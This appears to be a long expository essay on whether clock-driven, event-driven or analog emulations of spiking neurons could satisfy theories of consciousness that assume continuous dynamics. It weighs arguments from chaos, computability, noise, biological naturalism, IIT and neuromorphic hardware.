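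If an update and a delivery take equally long, shortening the time step from 1 to 0.1 ms makes the emulation 1.8 times slower, and shortening it from 0.1 to 0.01 ms makes it another 5.5 times slower. After that, the running time grows almost tenfold with each tenfold reduction in the step. Memory is a smaller problem at longer steps. The synapses would need about 1,300 terabytes at eight bytes each, so the storage for incoming spikes exceeds that amount only at 0.001 ms.

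Off-grid spikes avoid much of this extra computation. In the 12,800-neuron network, each incoming spike added about 2.7 times as much running time with the faster off-grid method as with a grid. At that ratio, an off-grid emulation of the cortex with a 0.1 ms step would take about a third as long as a grid-based one with a 0.01 ms step, and its spike times would probably be more accurate.

An emulation may need a very short step anyway. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* used a step of 0.005 ms for its Hodgkin–Huxley simulations. At 40 Hz, this step limits the phase error from rounding to 0.072°, and it is shorter than the roughly 0.02 ms that the 128-neuron network needed on a grid. If an emulation has to include ion channels to preserve a brain's functions, a theory of binding by synchrony might not require any more computation.

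The step also doesn't have to be the same for every neuron. Morrison and colleagues point out that each neuron could have its own step, or one that varies, as long as the program exchanges spikes at intervals no longer than the shortest delay. An emulation could then use a fine step for neurons that synchronize strongly or have detailed ion channels, and a coarser one for the rest.

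## Whether a discrete-time simulation can satisfy a theory of continuous dynamics

A clock-driven simulation jumps from one computed state to the next, however short its time step, while the voltages in a brain seem to change continuously. If a theory of consciousness assumes continuous dynamics, these jumps might rule out consciousness in an emulation even when its spike times are nearly perfect.

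A theory can assume continuous dynamics in three ways. It may use differential equations to describe the brain without claiming anything special about continuity, in which case a simulation with a small enough time step satisfies it. It may tie consciousness to an effect that only a continuous system shows, such as activity that never exactly repeats. Whether a simulation can satisfy that theory depends on whether the effect survives in the simulation. Or it may require a physical process that is itself continuous, whatever that process does, and then neither a smaller step nor event-driven simulation helps.

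### Continuous equations

With a short enough time step, a sound numerical method can come arbitrarily close to the solution of a differential equation over a fixed period. The exception is when a voltage only just reaches the threshold, so that a tiny error adds or removes a spike.

Spiking models are themselves not fully continuous. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* points out that differential equations imply continuous trajectories, but a conditional rule ("if *x* > 0, do this") needs a discrete change. The integrate-and-fire neuron contains such a rule, which instantly resets its voltage from 20 mV to zero.

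The smooth current in the equations is also an idealization. A current of 575 pA consists of about 3.6 million ions per millisecond, which cross the membrane one by one through channels that open and close abruptly. Someone can write $dV/dt$ without believing that the brain is continuous at every scale.

Binding by synchrony and the dynamic core hypothesis are about when neurons fire and how strongly they interact, so they require no more continuity than this. Integrated information theory (IIT) requires less, because its calculations use discrete updates and units with a finite number of states.

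### Chaos and long-run statistics

The best-known argument that continuous dynamics have effects a digital simulation can't reproduce is based on chaos. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) present it in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* before replying to it. The argument is that neurons can spike at any moment and their voltages can take any value, but a digital computer stores every number with finite precision. Because chaos magnifies tiny differences, a digital simulation can't follow a chaotic brain's exact trajectory and may reach a very different outcome.

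Klatzmann and Doerig reply that chaotic systems do not behave arbitrarily, because they stay on an attractor, the set of states they keep moving among. A simulation can therefore leave the original trajectory and still have the same long-run statistics. For example, weather forecasts go wrong within days, but computers can still reproduce how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move.

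Discretization sometimes destroys the statistics too. One example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Repeating this rule exactly gives, for almost every starting number, a chaotic sequence that visits all parts of the interval equally often. On an ordinary computer, each doubling shifts the binary digits one place to the left and fills the last place with a zero, so after about 50 steps the number reaches zero and stays there. If the program fills the last place with a random digit instead, the statistics are correct. Researchers therefore have to test whether a simulation preserves the relevant statistics. Pauli and colleagues did this for the polychronization network and found that most of the groups did not survive.

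Klatzmann and Doerig also want proponents to show that the difference matters for consciousness. One could, for example, test the prediction that a brain is conscious at some places on its attractor and not at others. It is hard to see how consciousness could depend on following one exact trajectory, because a stray molecule would soon push a chaotic brain onto another, and people do not lose consciousness whenever that happens. An emulation that diverges from the original may have different thoughts an hour later, just as the original would after a slight disturbance.

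*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger version by Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment, and that engineers design digital computers to suppress chaos. Engineers suppress chaos in the circuits, but the equations that the circuits solve can still be chaotic, as in any weather model. An emulation with a body could also exchange signals with its surroundings at every time step.

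However small the time step, a deterministic program with finite memory and no outside input must eventually repeat itself, as do the networks that Cessac and Viéville analysed, whereas a continuous system need not. In a large network, the first repetition may be too far off to observe, and random input prevents it. Even without random input, a theory that required activity never to repeat would have to explain how a repetition in the distant future could affect experience now.

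### What the non-computability theorems cover

Campero and colleagues also discuss a mathematical objection. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can compute. If consciousness depended on such a solution, no time step would be short enough for a digital simulation to reproduce it.

Pour-El and Richards's 1979 theorem concerns an ordinary differential equation constructed to have many solutions from the same starting point, none of them computable. When an equation of this type has only one solution, that solution is computable. Standard neuron equations have smooth right-hand sides, and so only one solution from a given starting point between spikes, which means the theorem does not apply to them.

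Their 1981 theorem concerns the wave equation in three dimensions, and here the solution is unique. A computer can calculate the starting wave to any accuracy, but not the wave at a later time. The example depends on a starting wave whose height is computable but whose slope is not. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong later showed that a program can compute the later wave if it is also given the slope to any desired accuracy. Voltage spreads along a nerve fibre's membrane more like heat than like a wave, and heat flow smooths out small irregularities, whereas a wave can focus them.

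The theorems rule out a single program that can compute the solution to any desired accuracy, but an emulation needs only one fixed accuracy. Even an uncomputable number has a finite decimal that close to it. An analog computer follows the equation physically, but this gives it no advantage in accuracy because its noise would hide all but the first few digits of the solution.

Spiking neurons also have a computability problem at the threshold. If the threshold is 20 mV and a voltage peaks at exactly that value, a program can calculate the peak to more and more digits without ever establishing that it reaches the threshold. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* says that Siegelmann and Fishman's theory of analog computing avoids this problem by forbidding such comparisons inside the system. In a network with varied input, a voltage has practically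 no chance of peaking exactly at the threshold, and in a brain, noise would randomly determine whether a neuron fires when its voltage peaks very close to it.

### Approximation below the noise

The philosopher David Chalmers has a more general reply to arguments from precision. Brains are noisy, so how they work can't depend on differences smaller than the noise. A discrete approximation finer than the noise may diverge from the original trajectory, but it will follow one the brain might have taken with slightly different noise.

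This is persuasive if "finer than the noise" has the right meaning. In the example neuron, voltage noise of 0.03 mV near the threshold shifts a spike by about 0.1 ms. A 0.1 ms grid delays the spike by 0.05 ms on average, so for one spike the error is smaller than the noise. Now suppose that 10,000 neurons fire in a volley and their noise is independent. The average time of the volley varies by only

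$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.001 \text{ ms}$$

because the individual shifts mostly cancel. The grid's delay does not cancel, and it is now 50 times larger than the noise. The grid also gives neurons identical spike times, which independent noise practically never does.

Chalmers's reply therefore works only if the errors are small compared with the noise in whatever the network responds to, including averages over many neurons. Off-grid spikes easily meet this condition, since an error of $10^{-14}$ ms is a hundred billion times smaller than the volley's noise of 0.001 ms. The equations should also include the brain's noise, so that the simulation follows a typical trajectory rather than an unusually quiet one.

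None of this will satisfy someone who thinks the continuous process itself is necessary, because an approximation to a current, however fine, is still a list of numbers.

### Milinkovic and Aru on hybrid computation

Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, defend a requirement of this kind, which they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute but think that the standard idea of computation fits brains badly. Their argument has five main steps:

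1. Ordinary computation executes an algorithm on discrete symbols, one step after another. The instruction set of a digital computer separates the algorithm from the circuits, so the same program can run on different hardware.
2. Brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous processes, such as changing voltages, chemical gradients and electric fields. Each affects the other.
3. A brain has little energy to spend. Keeping its levels of organization separate would cost too much, so processes in ion channels, cells and whole networks depend on one another.
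4. The physical process is therefore part of the computation, and the time the computation takes is physical time. A digital machine can approximate continuity, but a brain actually has it.
5. Consciousness may require this kind of computation.

They conclude that improving digital algorithms may never produce consciousness, at any speed or scale. They don't restrict consciousness to living tissue. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they say a new material could qualify if it had the right organization. They describe their conditions as necessary at best, so a machine that met them all might still not be conscious.

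There is good evidence that brains combine discrete and continuous signals. Some neurons never spike and instead transmit a graded voltage, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes. Electric fields from groups of neurons also change how readily other neurons fire. A simulation that includes only spikes leaves these effects out, and adding them requires new equations rather than a shorter time step. Electric fields act continuously and almost without delay, like the electrical synapses that event-driven programs handle badly, so a detailed emulation that includes them would probably have to be clock-driven.

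The step from brains to consciousness is much weaker. Milinkovic's evidence is a measure of how strongly large-scale activity depends on small-scale activity. This measure was higher in waking people than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon or in deep sleep. Ketamine sometimes preserved or raised it, which fits the vivid experiences people often report on the drug. REM sleep lowered it, which fits less well, since many of people's most vivid dreams happen then.

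Researchers calculate such measures from digital recordings, which are samples taken at fixed intervals. A simulation with the same statistics at those intervals would give the same result. The measurements support a link between consciousness and interaction across scales, but they can't show that the interaction has to be continuous.

Milinkovic and Aru do suggest a role for continuity, since a subject has to distinguish itself from its surroundings and continuous fields could help establish the boundary. Some electric fish, for example, send out discrete pulses and sense how nearby objects distort the resulting field. But this shows only that a field is useful for this purpose, and a simulated fish could use a simulated field in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) makes the same criticism more broadly, arguing that Milinkovic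 and Aru have not established that hybrid dynamics constitute consciousness rather than just being a feature of how biology happens to produce it.

### Seth on life and physical time

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues more broadly that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Two of his premises involve continuity.

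Seth first argues that Turing's definition of computation has limits, and lists functions that involve continuous variables, randomness or unbounded sensitivity to starting conditions as examples of what lies outside it. Digital computers can generally only approximate these functions. *Computation & Consciousness* objects that arguments like Seth's rest on an ambiguity in what "computation" means in mathematics. For example, no program can print all the digits of most sines, but a program can calculate a sine to any desired accuracy, and mathematicians call such functions computable. Seth's premise is true if computing a function means producing its exact value, but false for many continuous functions if an arbitrarily good approximation is enough.

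Seth's other premise, about time, does not depend on accuracy. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him as saying that in computation "only sequence matters". A microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps of an algorithm without changing it. Brains, in contrast, can't operate outside physical, continuous time. He adds that evolution had no obvious reason to separate software from hardware in the brain, because keeping them separate uses energy.

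A spiking simulation fits his description of computation. An operator could stop it for a year between two time steps, and the simulated neurons would fire exactly as they would have without the break. Halving the time step doubles the number of points at which the operator could stop it. Running the simulation in real time, as SpiNNaker's designers intended, ties simulated time to physical time but still leaves gaps between updates.

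Campero and colleagues treat physical time as a smaller obstacle than Seth does. They describe puzzles that Derek Shiller has raised, such as whether an experience stretches over a thousand years if someone pauses the computation halfway through for that long. But in real-time computing, engineers already count a correct result that comes too late as a failure. A definition of conscious computation could likewise include timing and stay close to the idea that consciousness is computational. This would settle how long a simulated second may take, but not whether the process has to be continuous during that second.

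Even an entirely continuous machine might not satisfy Seth, whose main requirement is life. Kleiner replies in a commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, some non-living machines could have them.

### Whether an experiment could test the requirement

Klatzmann and Doerig divide views like these according to whether biology makes a difference to information processing. Suppose surgeons replace part of a patient's brain with a digital chip that does the same processing, and the patient behaves and reports experiences exactly as before. Someone who thinks the biological process matters in itself may still say the experiences have changed or disappeared. No report or behaviour could support this claim, because by assumption both are the same as before.

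The same reasoning applies to a requirement for a continuous process. If continuity changes what the brain can do, the requirement is a claim about the effects of continuity, and experimenters can look for those effects in brains and in simulations with shorter and shorter steps. If continuity makes no such difference, they cannot test the requirement. Klatzmann and Doerig concede that an untestable claim could still be true. Their argument also relies on behaviour and reports as the final evidence about consciousness, a premise that IIT's proponents do not accept.

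### States between events

An event-driven simulation can have the most accurate spike times of any digital method, but it computes nothing between events. This matters if consciousness depends on the changing voltages and not only on the spikes.

Take the neuron with a constant current of 575 pA, starting from reset. After 10.95 ms its exact voltage is 15.31 mV. The computer's memory contains the following values at that moment of simulated time:

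| Simulation | Voltage in memory | Error in the first spike's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms grid | 14.54 mV | 0.63 ms |
| 0.1 ms grid | 15.27 mV | 0.03 ms |
| Event-driven | 0 mV | close to the limit of the arithmetic |

At 10.95 ms, the event-driven program hasn't updated the neuron since the start, when the voltage was zero, and it won't do so again until the neuron fires at 20.37 ms. It could calculate the voltage at 10.95 ms if needed, using the stored voltage, the time of the last update and the formula, but nothing in the computer is rising as the neuron's voltage should.

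The event-driven program therefore has the most accurate spike time of the three but the least accurate voltage in memory. It is the best of the three under a theory of binding by synchrony, but the 0.1 ms grid is better under a theory that requires the whole trajectory, though even that grid has only 10 values per millisecond. Artificial events could fill in the gaps in an event-driven simulation, but they would leave the spikes unchanged and bring back most of the computation that a time grid needs.

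Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, argues that whether a machine can be conscious depends on when it computes as well as what it computes. He proves that a system can realize each ingredient of a state within a period without ever realizing them all together. When a single processor updates 128 neurons in turn, 64 are at the new time and 64 at the old one halfway through the step. At the end of the step, all the stored voltages again belong to the same simulated moment. A shorter step reduces the mismatch in simulated time, but the processor still updates the neurons one after another. In an event-driven program, each stored voltage dates from that neuron's own last event, so the voltages may never all belong to the same simulated moment.

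### Kanai and Ma's realization condition

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, ask what a simulation must share with a brain if consciousness depends on causal organization. They require the machine's own physical states to correspond to the brain's relevant states, and each state to lead to the counterpart of the brain's next state. Intervening on any relevant internal part must also have the corresponding effect. They do not consider matching the brain's outputs enough, or a mapping invented by an observer. If the body or surroundings are part of the conscious system, the machine needs counterparts of those too.

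Kanai and Ma illustrate this with two variables, *x* and *y*, that are each 0 or 1. At every update, *x* takes the old value of *y*. The new *y* is 1 if the old *x* and an outside input differ, and 0 if they agree. A machine that stores *x* and *y* in two memory cells meets the condition. A table that lists the correct output for every sequence of inputs does not, because it has no part corresponding to *y* that an experimenter could change. A clock-driven brain simulation looks more like the machine with memory cells, because it keeps each neuron's voltage in memory, and changing the stored number changes later spikes. They consider it an open question whether an ordinary computer fully meets the condition.

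The theory's mathematics so far covers only discrete time, a finite number of states and no randomness. A continuous neuron doesn't fit easily, because a state's group and the input must together determine the next group. Suppose the groups are 1 mV wide and the example neuron is somewhere between 19 and 20 mV. From 19.1 mV it reaches 19.47 mV after 1 ms and does not fire, but from 19.9 mV it crosses the threshold and fires, so the group doesn't determine what happens next. A boundary at 19.68 mV would separate the two cases, but it would require another boundary for the step before, and every other input current would require different boundaries.

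Kanai and Ma therefore add an approximate version. Let *ε* be an upper limit on the difference between the organization of the brain and that of the machine, by some suitable measure, and suppose that a small change in organization can cause only a limited change in experience. Then

$$\text{difference in experience} < L\,\varepsilon$$

where *L* is a constant that describes how sensitive experience is to organization. If *ε* shrinks in proportion to the time step, so does the possible difference in experience.

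This makes precise the hope that a small enough time step will suffice, but it rests on an assumption that may be false. Nobody knows the value of *L*, and if experience can switch on or off abruptly as the organization changes, no finite *L* exists near the switching point. Kanai and Ma also say that if consciousness depends on precise continuous dynamics, the measure of difference has to include the continuous variables. Their condition therefore doesn't settle whether continuity matters, and anyone who thinks it does has to name the variables and explain why they matter.

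### Stored-program computers in integrated information theory

According to IIT, a brain simulation on an ordinary computer would fail for a reason unrelated to continuity. Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 argument by Graham Findlay and colleagues that a stored-program computer can simulate another system with complete functional equivalence and still not have the same experience. Stored-program computers keep their instructions in memory and carry them out with a general-purpose processor.

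According to IIT, experience depends on the causal power of physical parts. Shortening the time step from 1 to 0.01 ms changes the numbers in memory and makes the processor carry out more instructions, but it doesn't change the wiring. Event-driven simulation runs on the same wiring. If Findlay and colleagues are right, the computer lacks the brain's experience at every step size. The simulated system in their argument consists of on-off units, so the computer could reproduce its behaviour exactly, without rounding.

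Campero and colleagues reproduce an example of three systems that perform the same function but have different causal structures. Each system has three on-off units, counts eight inputs and then produces an output. The systems pass through their eight overall states in the same pattern, but their units are connected differently. The first has a high value of Φ, the second has a lower one, and the third splits into two smaller systems with very little Φ.

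Chalmers has asked why IIT does not count the simulated units, since the theory is supposed to be applied at all levels of description. Campero and colleagues answer that Φ is low at every level because the simulated units affect one another only through shared components such as the processor. Kanai and Ma object that starting from the hardware components is itself a choice made by an outside observer. They also question the rule that consciousness exists only at the level where integrated information is greatest. Without that rule, a simulation could support experience at its own level however much integrated information the hardware has. Better numerical methods won't resolve this dispute, because it is about which physical units count.

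### Analog hardware

Analog neuromorphic hardware replaces the calculation with a physical process. In BrainScaleS, a system developed at Heidelberg University, each neuron is an electronic circuit. The voltage on a capacitor represents the membrane voltage, rising as current flows in and falling as charge leaks away. The circuit's physics makes the voltage follow its equation, so the neuron's dynamics have no time step. When the voltage reaches the threshold, the circuit sends a digital pulse to other neurons.

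The digital part can still bring back a time grid. The second version of BrainScaleS runs about 1,000 times faster than a brain. If its pulses could be sent only on the ticks of a 100 MHz clock, the ticks would be 10 nanoseconds apart, or 0.01 ms of model time. This is about the timing precision that the 128-neuron network of Hansel and colleagues needed.

Analog circuits, which run in continuous time, can also produce inaccurate spike times because no two circuits are exactly alike. If one circuit's current is 1% too strong, the example neuron receives 580.75 pA instead of 575 pA, and its period falls from 20.37 to 19.73 ms. This 0.64 ms error is about as large as the one from rounding to a 1 ms grid. Differences between circuits tend to make neurons fire at different times, so analog hardware is less prone to artifactual synchrony but may lose synchrony that the model should have.

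Analog neuromorphic chips would satisfy a theory that requires only a continuous voltage in each neuron. Milinkovic mentions neuromorphic, fluid and field-based machines as possible routes to consciousness, but today's analog chips would probably meet only part of his and Aru's requirements. The chips' circuits combine continuous voltages with discrete pulses, but engineers have kept the levels of the design separate, and the power supply does not shape a chip's organization the way a limited energy budget shapes a brain's. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes non-computational physical organization outside biology as the most plausible route to artificial consciousness. However, it also says the processes must be metabolic and self-maintaining, which would exclude these chips. Campero and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic systems could be conscious, even if the case against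 digital ones succeeds.

Being analog is also different from being continuous. As Campero and colleagues explain, Corey Maley defines a representation as analog if the physical quantity gets larger as what it represents gets larger. A clock hand that jumps once a second is analog in this sense, although it moves in steps. A digital computer stores 19.95 mV as a pattern of bits, and no physical quantity in the pattern has to get larger when the number does.

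Some circuits store voltages as charge on capacitors and update them only at the ticks of a clock, so a theory that requires analog representation could accept a machine with a time step. A digital simulation would not satisfy that theory however short its time step, because a shorter step produces more bit patterns but does not change how they represent the voltage.

BrainScaleS runs a thousand times faster than a brain, so a process that lasts 300 ms in a brain would take 0.3 ms on the chip. The chip's voltages would still change continuously, and nobody could pause them between steps. A theorist who thinks that physical time is essential has to say whether continuity is enough or whether the process must also last as long as it does in a brain.
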